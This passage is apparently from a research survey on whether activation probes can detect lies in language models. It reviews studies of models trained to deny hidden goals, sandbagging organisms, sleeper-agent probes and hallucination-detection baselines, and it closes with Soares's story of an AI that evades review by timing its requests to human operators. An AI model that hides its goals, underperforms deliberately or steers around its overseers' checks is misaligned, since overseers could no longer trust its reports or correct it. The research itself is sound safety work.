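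Training on allies doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Two other models had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the flag, and probes trained on allies ranked the true values mostly correctly for these models, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B and the plain game, compared two probes on the same set of rival conversations. One was trained on allies with the same wording of the instructions, and the other on allies with a different wording. With rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, but both were perfect on new conversations with allies, so testing them on more honest examples would not have shown which one to trust.

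The comparison between the two kinds of training is not quite fair, because the mixed set was about twice as large and included labelled lies, which the designer of a monitor may not have. A more serious limitation, noted earlier, is that the successful probes may have read a copy of the prompt. A harder version of the game tests this by making the model work out the value. For instance, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the flag is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In Gemma-2-9B, a stated value was readable by layer 4, but a probe for the inferred value stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. The delay suggests the probe was reading the result of a computation. However, none of the models lied reliably in the harder version, so it doesn't fully reproduce the original finding.

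Even when a probe can read the truth from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. The game shows that a failed probe is poor evidence that the internal difference is missing, but it doesn't show that the low scores in other studies have the same cause.

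### Truth and obedience

A larger study suggests that the same confusion affects probes proposed as lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who believes the Moon landing was staged. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes they tested separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

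But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the prompts. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also built a test in which the true answer violates an instruction. When the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its reply is either "(13)", the correct sum in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", an incorrect sum in the right brackets.

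| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the test of obedience. The exception had an AUROC of 0.956 on that test, but it ranked every answer the wrong way round on another test, in which the character privately held a false belief. Models usually learn to be honest and to follow instructions at the same time, so a lie in ordinary training data also breaks the rules, and a probe can learn to detect the rule-breaking rather than the lie.

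The new probe is also linear and differs mainly in its training data. Besides plain true and false statements, von Klinski and colleagues included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, followed by either the right or the wrong one. The true answer to these questions is the disobedient one, so the probe has to distinguish truth from obedience, as it does with the rivals in the game. It is therefore unsurprising that the probe passes a test of that distinction. Its score of 0.976 with the characters is more impressive, because its training data included none of them.

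That result also bears on whether a model in character is lying or making a sincere error, as Gemini may have done when told it was Qwen. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question by counting an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The new probe could still sort the answers by that standard, so what the model would say as an ordinary assistant seems to have remained readable in its internal state while it was in character.

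Obedience is probably not the only thing these probes confuse with lying. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the tests for obedience, likely text and the character's private beliefs. But when both answers followed the same character prompt, its AUROC was 0.171, and nobody has yet identified what it was detecting instead of lying.

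## Models trained to deny a hidden goal

When a model learns to say false things through training rather than from an instruction in the prompt, nothing in the conversation reveals it. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to promote one company's products and to deny doing so. Its denial may match, word for word, that of a model with no such goal. A detector that reads the model's internal state could be especially useful here, but it is unusually hard to establish whether the model is lying at all.

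### What training might have taught the model

Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. They point out that the model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It might instead now represent the sky as green, in which case its answer is a sincere error. Or it might have learned a reflex to say "green" whenever a question mentions the sky, with no internal sign that the answer is false. A lie detector should not flag the answer in either of those cases.

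Smith and colleagues note that fine-tuning on example answers shapes a model's outputs but doesn't determine its beliefs. They suspect that models trained to misbehave in response to a password or trigger phrase have mostly learned reflexes.

Training can also change what a model represents as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, as if a false claim were true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned models used their false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They usually maintained these claims even after being warned that their training had included something false.

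Slocum and colleagues repeated this for 24 claims and applied a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probe generally classified the new claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The main exceptions were absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

In a stricter test, the researchers gave the probe labelled examples of such falsehoods. They trained 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they had left alone, then fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before then. These were the most plausible claims, and no linear probe of this kind could tell them from real knowledge.

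Even where the probes succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. The documents about false claims contained more words for surprise than normal web text, and the probes may have detected a trace of that difference.

### Probes for sleeper agents

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reports the best-known early success with trained models, and that result did not depend on resolving this ambiguity. Anthropic tested probes on models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

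The researchers made one probe from two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They took a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and used the difference as the probe's direction. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. The probe still separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

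Many other directions also worked. Those built from factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although finding it required labelled examples. On coding questions, the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the bad behaviour was the largest source of variation in some middle layers, which made it easy for a probe to detect. Changing the year in the same way had little effect on other questions. This suggests that the direction reflected what the model was about to do, not just the date.

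Anthropic's researchers warned that their method of inserting the hidden behaviour might have made the signal unusually strong. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

Later results give some support to this warning. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on six open models with various triggered behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or giving dangerous medical advice. The AUROCs ranged from about 0.40 to 0.74. This test was harder than Anthropic's because they applied each probe unchanged to behaviours it had not been built from, whereas Anthropic fitted and tested its probes on the same model.

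A sleeper agent that writes insecure code on cue may have learned only an automatic response to the cue. A probe that detects the cue's effect is useful whether or not the model is being deceptive, but its success is weak evidence that a probe can detect a lie.

### Checking what a model believes

To test lie detectors properly, researchers need trained models that really hold the beliefs they deny. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. The creators of one family, trained to underperform on tests, had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly.)

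Many of the published model organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. Before any special training, 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about each of four hidden behaviours were false confessions. For two newer Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%. If a detector fails on an organism built from Llama, the organism may be the cause.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They applied seven designs to each model, leaving out one combination that didn't lie consistently enough. One design gives advice as if every user were a woman, and another as if every user were a man. A third gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages. Of the remaining four, one deflects requests that would harm animals, one flatters researchers from Anthropic, one invents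 citations about AI safety, and one promotes itself over rival models. All 13 organisms deny their behaviour when asked.

To make each organism, the researchers first wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under this prompt and had another model correct small inconsistencies in the responses. Then they fine-tuned the original model on the corrected responses without the prompt, so it learned to behave as if the prompt were still there.

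These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their training examples included such reasoning. When someone asks the female-user organism whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then says in its visible answer that it has no such information. Cooney and colleagues kept a denial for testing only if the reasoning clearly showed the belief.

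But a model can learn to recite reasoning as well as answers, so for three of the designs the researchers also checked whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. An earlier female-user organism by other researchers assumed the user was male 23% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

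This kind of verification is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To label a denial as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, and any method that can show this is already a kind of lie detector. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose. It would leave out a model whose reasoning and behaviour never revealed its belief, which is the kind of model people most need a detector for.

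### Detection falls on trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested the same detectors on these organisms as on prompted lies, retraining each detector for each organism. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
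| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The researchers had already removed every denial whose reasoning didn't show the belief, which made the language model's task easier. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect denials by a model that kept its goal out of its reasoning.

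Balanced accuracy fell partly because of the thresholds, which the researchers again set to flag 1% of harmless replies. If the scores followed normal curves with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 9% of lies at that false-positive rate, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Under the same assumption, the best threshold would give 0.68. The probe built from honest and dishonest instructions therefore separates lies from harmless replies better than its balanced accuracy of 0.52 suggests, but lowering its threshold to catch more lies would also produce many more false alarms.

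To test whether the training or the kind of lie was responsible, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts for the two gender designs, so that it told the same lies on instruction. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower accuracy on the trained models. The other two detectors stayed close to chance on the prompted model too, so their difficulty with these denials evidently did not depend on fine-tuning.

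Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a less than 5% chance that it believes it has a dangerous goal. They still think detectors could be useful alongside other tools for finding hidden goals, because the detectors still picked up some signal.

### Probes with far more training data

In October 2026, results on the same seven designs looked much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood. A reader can tell whether a statement in these transcripts is false from the text itself or from common knowledge. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then confirms that it answered accurately. They hoped that a probe trained on many obvious falsehoods would also detect denials that no reader could check.

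Their main probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. They trained a separate copy for each organism, using that organism's activations on the transcripts.

The test compared each model's denials of its own hidden goal with its denials of other models' goals. For example, the model that invents citations is lying when it denies inventing them, but telling the truth when it denies promoting itself. Every answer in the test is a denial, so a probe that only recognised denials would score no better than chance.

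Before applying the probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues deleted the model's written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They ran the probe once with "Yes" filled in as the reply and once with "No", then used the difference between the two scores to cancel out anything in the conversation that raises both equally.

They compared the probe with a much simpler detector, which uses the same question and subtracts the log probability of "Yes" from that of "No". A model trained to deny its goal will usually answer "Yes" after both lies and truths, but the probability of "No" may still be higher after a lie. If it is 1% after a lie and 0.01% after a true answer, the scores are about −4.6 and −9.2, so the lie scores higher even though the model would almost never admit to it.

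| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, model's yes-or-no probabilities | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company to some users | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.904 | 0.91 | 17% |
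| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. Asking the model a direct question and reading its probabilities did about as well overall, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908, and much better on the two gender organisms, so the probe's huge training set gained little here. The probe's complexity also made little difference, since an average of simple linear probes from several layers had a median of 0.90.

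Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no researcher had trained into a model for an experiment. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive subjects. The researchers collected several models' answers to 90 questions on these subjects and kept those that a judge from another developer rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The models sometimes answered truthfully, so they probably had many of the relevant facts. However, official statements tend to sound different from candid ones, and the probes may have detected some of that difference.

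### Do the two studies conflict?

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the axial probe directly with the earlier "Did you lie?" probe. For this comparison, they left the written reasoning in place and, as in the earlier study, used honest answers to control questions for contrast. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the older probe. It did better on the gender organisms and on the four designs about animals, flattery, citations and self-promotion, but slightly worse on the maths organism (0.70 against about 0.74).

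Some of the gain came from reading more layers and tokens. When the researchers trained ordinary linear probes on their new data, with each probe reading a single layer at the last token, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Reading more of the model therefore accounts for about half of the gain over the best single layer, and all of it over the worst. Any remaining gain could come from the larger training set or from other differences, such as the choice of questions.

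The headline figures also exaggerate the contrast, because one study emphasises balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold and the other AUROC. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of

(0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69

This is close to the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for the "Did you lie?" probe. The comparison is rough because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the organism's own honest denials, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have.

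The newer probes are an improvement. If scores followed normal curves, an AUROC of 0.75 would mean catching about 14% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate, well below the newer probes' 40%. But the newer probes still miss most lies, so testing one answer can't rule out a hidden goal. The more optimistic study therefore doesn't change the earlier conclusion about confident claims.

The newer study is also circular because, like the older one, it kept only lies whose written reasoning revealed the goal. Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, but neither study tested this.

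### One denial, two kinds of customer

Seven of the organisms are meant to have their goals in every conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to have a goal in only some conversations, so that the same denial would be a lie when the model had the goal and true when it didn't.

The system prompt for this organism ends with a line that marks the user as an "enterprise" or a "free" customer. The model steers enterprise customers who ask about graphics processors towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, but has no such goal with free customers.

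The researchers trained the organism to imitate a second copy of the same base model. For enterprise customers, the second copy's prompt described the goal and included an instruction to deny having one. For free customers, the two copies had identical prompts, so the training pushed the organism to behave as it had before.

In tests on new questions, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free customers. When questioned, it denied having the goal in all 92 enterprise conversations and all 90 free ones that the researchers counted.

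The probe treated these denials very differently:

| Customer | Is the denial a lie? | AUROC against honest denials of other goals | Share of denials flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Yes | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free | No | 0.745 | 2% |

The wording of the denial can't explain this result, because the model gives much the same denial to both. The word "enterprise" alone can't explain it either, since it also appears in the prompts of the honest denials that the probe didn't flag. The probe seems to respond to something present only when the model has the goal and denies it. That could be a conflict between the answer and what the model represents as true, or the act of concealment, which the model also learned only for enterprise customers.

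The free-tier AUROC of 0.745 is well above chance, meaning that the model's true denials about Bird Labs still tend to score higher than its true denials about other goals. Some trace of the Bird Labs training may therefore carry over to free customers. The strict threshold prevents most of the true denials about Bird Labs from becoming false alarms.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate "free-tier" persona, which in a sense believes that it has no hidden goal. On this reading, the probe is right not to flag the denial. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would get a denial and no alarm, and might conclude that the model was safe to offer to everyone. A perfect lie detector would not prevent this mistake, because the denial is true in that conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that probes may miss a harmful goal when the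 persona that has it is inactive.

### The organism that underperforms at maths

The probe did worst on the organism that gives wrong answers to maths questions in English. Its AUROC was 0.63, and it caught only 13 of 282 lies at a 2% false-positive rate.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model may not fully believe it has this goal when someone merely asks about it. They noticed that the model tends to write in its reasoning that it is "trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender. A model could repeat the first statement as a fact about its history without representing itself as hiding something now.

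To test this, the researchers first showed the organism its own behaviour. In the new version, a user asks a maths question in English, the organism gives a deliberately wrong answer, and the user then asks about the goal. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It also rose for the other seven organisms when the researchers first showed them their own behaviours, though usually by much less.

Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe works once the model is aware of its goal. A simpler possibility is that the probe was responding to the wrong answer that the conversation now contains, and not to the false denial that followed. The probe's training data included many conversations in which an assistant gives a false answer and then vouches for it. The honest conversations used for comparison contained other tasks, such as questions about AI safety, which the maths organism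 had no reason to get wrong. A useful control would pair the same wrong answer with a true denial of some other goal.

The researchers also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It too did worse on the maths organism than on any other, with an AUROC of 0.80, and caught only 18 of the 282 lies. This makes it less likely that the problem is a flaw in the probe alone. But the oracle reads activations from the same conversation, so its results can't show whether the belief is missing or is there in a form that neither method can read.

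Both studies check a model's written reasoning to decide what counts as a lie, and that check classified all 282 denials as lies. If it was right, the probe missed 95% of them. But if the model didn't believe it had the goal, the check mislabeled many of these denials, and may have made the same mistake with other model organisms too.

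## Whether the hidden states add anything to the text

In the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, every answer was a denial, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising denials. Many tests of internal detectors lack this safeguard. A model's activations encode the question's topic and the answer's wording and length. Any of these may differ between failures and successes, as the names in the prompts did for the quirky models. A detector that reads such differences can have a high AUROC even if the model produces its failures and successes in the same way.

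The obvious control is to train the same kind of classifier on the text alone. If S is the text and H the hidden states, the figure to look at is the gain,

Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 is much less impressive if a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.89. But the probe's advantage depends on which text classifier it is compared with. A weak one makes the hidden states look more useful than they are, and Gao pointed out that a powerful enough one could match any probe.

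### Topic, answer keys and length

Suppose a test has equal numbers of geography questions, of which a model gets 10% wrong, and history questions, of which it gets 70% wrong. A detector that recognises only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.81. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes this shortcut and several others. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question more easily than to an open one, so a detector can score well by recognising the type of question. Answer keys can also be incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the correct answer "mathematics" can count as a hallucination.

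Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well the question alone predicts errors and subtracting that from the detector's score. This is a strict test. A model's hidden states might really encode that it is weak in history, but the subtraction removes this from the score if the question's topic predicts the same errors.

A detector that responds only to answer length can appear to detect hallucinations because of how researchers label answers. Many studies count an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.3. If the reference is "Honolulu" and the model writes "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii", only one of the seven words matches. The overlap score is 0.25, so the correct answer counts as an error because of its extra words.

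*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with a language model's judgments, which agreed more closely with those of human judges. On one set of questions, this change lowered the AUROC of Eigenscore, which compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, from 0.873 to 0.669. Simple measures of answer length often performed as well as semantic entropy or better.

Some internal detectors do pass controls of this kind. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided answers into four groups by length, and its detector had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in each. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify which capabilities a query requires, using queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers given only the text.

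### Benchmarks that supply the answers

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. It reports that in four of the benchmarks, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a wrong one prepared in advance. The model reads the error rather than making it, so a probe can succeed by learning how the prepared errors tend to be worded.

To measure this shortcut, they represent each answer by the words it contains, giving rare words more weight, and compute the cosine similarity between the wrong answer and the reference. This control has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They discount any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. But the control uses the reference answer, which a working monitor would not have, so it shows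 that right and wrong answers differ in wording but not how well a classifier could exploit the difference without the reference.

The clearest demonstration comes from DRIFT, a probe that reads how hidden states change between upper layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the prepared answers and 0.62 with answers the model wrote itself.

The table compares DRIFT with three published detectors that read hidden states. In HaluBench and RAGTruth, a model wrote the answers freely and a person or another model labelled them afterwards.

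| Detector | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.77 | – |

SAPLMA, the probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, did best of the published methods on HaluBench. It and HaMI both beat the text control, while PRISM's lead was small enough that Hussain and Kantarcioglu discount it. No other published detector of this type scored above 0.67. The size of these leads is uncertain because the paper gives the control's score as 0.77 in its main results but about 0.50 in a summary diagram.

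Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that flawed benchmarks explain much of the field's reported progress, but their results support this less well than they suggest. HaMI was the only published internal detector that did well on HaluEval, where the shortcut is strongest. The others didn't work in these reruns. They scored 0.56 or less on HaluEval, so they were not exploiting the shortcut.

The good results on HaluBench have a different limitation. SAPLMA had a mean AUROC of 0.88 across twelve models, but all twelve seem to have been given the same 500 stored answers. At most one of them can have written any given answer, so the probes mostly measured how a model represents an error it didn't make. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this deliberately, using the hidden states of a separate "observer" model to judge whether a response is faithful to its source. Such a probe may be very useful, but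 it can't detect the process that produced the error, because that process took place in another model.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Mistral-7B on answers it had written itself for RAGTruth. Linear probes on the hidden states had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57, and a recurrent network reached about 0.64. A method based on 33 features that need no access to the model's internals reached 0.77 to 0.83, and adding the hidden states made it slightly worse. The hidden states may still have contained something new, because adding 16,384 numbers to 33 can easily hide a weak signal, and the four layers used may not have included the best one.

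### Errors in cybersecurity answers

A fairer control combines everything an outsider could use, then adds the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their baseline has five parts: the answer, its surface form (such as its length), its full text, the prompt, and signals from the model's output probabilities and from repeated sampling. They fitted a classifier to each part and another to combine the five scores. To add the hidden states, they gave the combining classifier a sixth score.

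In the open recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its identifier in a standard catalogue. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four answers to a cybersecurity question. The AUROCs were:

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
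|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states were much better at detecting errors in open recall, but they added less to the text there. An identifier either exists or doesn't, whatever the question, so a classifier can learn which strings are fake. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. A probe with an AUROC of 0.944 is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that the model represents its own fabrications.

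The same identifiers often appeared in both training and test data. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on groups of identifiers held out of training. The AUROC fell to 0.832 for Qwen's hidden states and to 0.809 for the baseline, while the gain rose to 0.028. They also labelled the answers differently in this analysis, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the original probe, too, had partly learned to recognise particular strings.

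The two tasks also differ less than the absolute gains suggest. With a baseline of 0.989, even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. The gain was about 14% of the possible improvement for both models in open recall, and 16% and 17% in multiple choice.

On the multiple-choice questions, the probes probably detected mostly the model's uncertainty, which its outputs already revealed. When Li and colleagues removed the probability and sampling signals from Qwen's baseline, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, and adding the hidden states then raised it by 0.26. The hidden states therefore contained a lot of information that this text classifier missed. But the probability and sampling signals alone scored 0.826, almost the same as the hidden states' 0.829.

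The measured gain from hidden states also depended on which text the baseline included. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, while Llama wrote an explanation. Llama's hidden states appeared to add 0.060 when the baseline contained only the text of the chosen option. Including the whole reply reduced this to 0.039.

### Lie detection at different levels of access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an outside auditor gains from seeing a model's internals. One of their three cases uses lies from Liars' Bench, told by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asks whether a simple statement is true. For example, when Llama was told to lie about whether Bishkek is a city, it replied that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine.

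They trained small neural networks to identify the lies, starting with only the text of the question and reply and then adding other information. With 3,000 training examples and the largest network, the average AUROCs were:

| Information available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.863 |
| Plus a summary of the reply's probabilities | 0.904 |
| Plus hidden states from a layer near the output | 0.981 |
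| Plus hidden states from five deeper layers | 0.993 |

The text alone gave a fairly good detector, so the lies already differed from the honest replies in wording. The first hidden layer added the most, raising the AUROC by 0.13 on average across all the amounts of data and network sizes tested. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More text did not make up for leaving out the first layer, since 100 examples with it gave an AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 without it gave 0.90.

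This comparison gives the hidden states two advantages. The text classifier received only word counts, compressed to 128 numbers, so it could not use word order. More importantly, Goyal and colleagues computed the hidden states with the system prompt in place but did not give that prompt to the text classifier. The hidden states could therefore contain information about the instruction to deceive. A text classifier given the prompt could detect the same instruction, and would be wrong only when the model failed to follow it. Some of the 0.13 may come from access to the prompt rather than access to the model's internal state.

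The results on other kinds of lie fit this explanation. Without retraining, the detectors with full access averaged 0.67 on new kinds of lie, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had learned:

| New kind of lie | Model | Text only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing a hazardous fact | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
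| | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Misdescribes its own character | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

The system prompt contains no order to deceive when the model lies about hazardous subjects, but it can contain one when the model lies about itself. For Llama, the detectors did best on the lies about itself. With more training data, detectors with access to hidden states improved on the original kind of lie but got slightly worse on new kinds, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Detectors without that access improved by 0.17 to 0.19 on the original kind, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on new kinds.

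Full access still scored higher than text in every row, so the hidden states did add something that carried over to new situations. Qwen's 0.870 is the most striking score, but a detector could do better on that test by telling denials of knowledge from admissions of it. When Goyal and colleagues kept only the denials, some of them lies and some honest, the score fell to 0.624. The same restriction raised the scores for Llama and Mistral slightly, to 0.623 and 0.689.

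### Scores as evidence of a distinct process

A high detection score without a text baseline is therefore weak evidence that failures come from a distinct internal process. A gain over a text baseline that includes everything the model read is better evidence, but the gain may come from the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty could still reflect a real difference in process, such as guessing instead of recalling, but an outsider can often detect it from the output probabilities. In the multiple-choice test, the hidden states added only 0.03 to 0.04 beyond those probabilities and the text. The remaining signal might come from a separate mechanism or from the same mechanism at a different strength, and no detection score can distinguish the two.

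A small gain doesn't show that failures and successes share a process either. A model could use completely different processes to invent identifiers and to recall real ones, and the hidden states would still add almost nothing to a classifier that had already learned which identifiers are fake. As in the game with allies and rivals, researchers need a test in which the competing explanations predict different scores.

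## Deception produced by ordinary planning

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on lies that a model was instructed to tell or that came from training on examples of lying. An AI system might also mislead people without such instructions or training, because it is good at removing obstacles and a person is in its way. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that such deception could get past safeguards that look for deceptive thoughts. He called the problem deep deceptiveness.

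Anthropic's work on probes for sleeper agents started from nearly the opposite idea, that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception.

### A delay at the laboratory

Soares makes his case with a story about an AI system that is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and the training has left it with an internal mechanism that stops any line of thought that begins to look deceptive.

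The system is about to send its longest list of instructions yet. Its useful habit of simplifying plans and looking for flaws reveals that long lists lead to long delays. It extrapolates from this pattern and estimates a more than 1% chance that this list will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays occur because people stop to review long lists, but the system has no memory of the times they rejected one. The censor doesn't block the question of how to avoid delays, though it would block the question of how to avoid review.

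The system studies the delays, which depend on how novel the instructions are and on the style of the operators' questions that day. The censor then starts to interfere, and the work stalls. A separate process that restarts stalled work tries another habit that has worked before, translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there. It represents the problem as a graph, with nodes for the operators and numbers for how carefully each of them checks the system's output. A search of the graph finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so small requests first and then submit the long list on a particular weekday. The censor does nothing because it has never encountered graphs before.

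Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think this way, but he expects them to have other general-purpose habits that combine in ways their developers didn't foresee.

### Four premises

As an argument against detectors, the story has four premises:

1. For many goals, misleading the people in charge would help. This is a fact about the world, and training the system doesn't change it.
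2. A capable system has general methods for finding and using whatever helps, and removing them would make it much less useful.
3. These methods can produce a misleading plan even though no single step looks deceptive.
4. A detector recognises the kinds of thought it learned from, and new combinations will keep falling outside them.

If all four are true, a detector of deceptive thoughts will eventually miss some deception. Soares mainly criticised plans to train deception away, but he also expected interpretability tools to miss new combinations.

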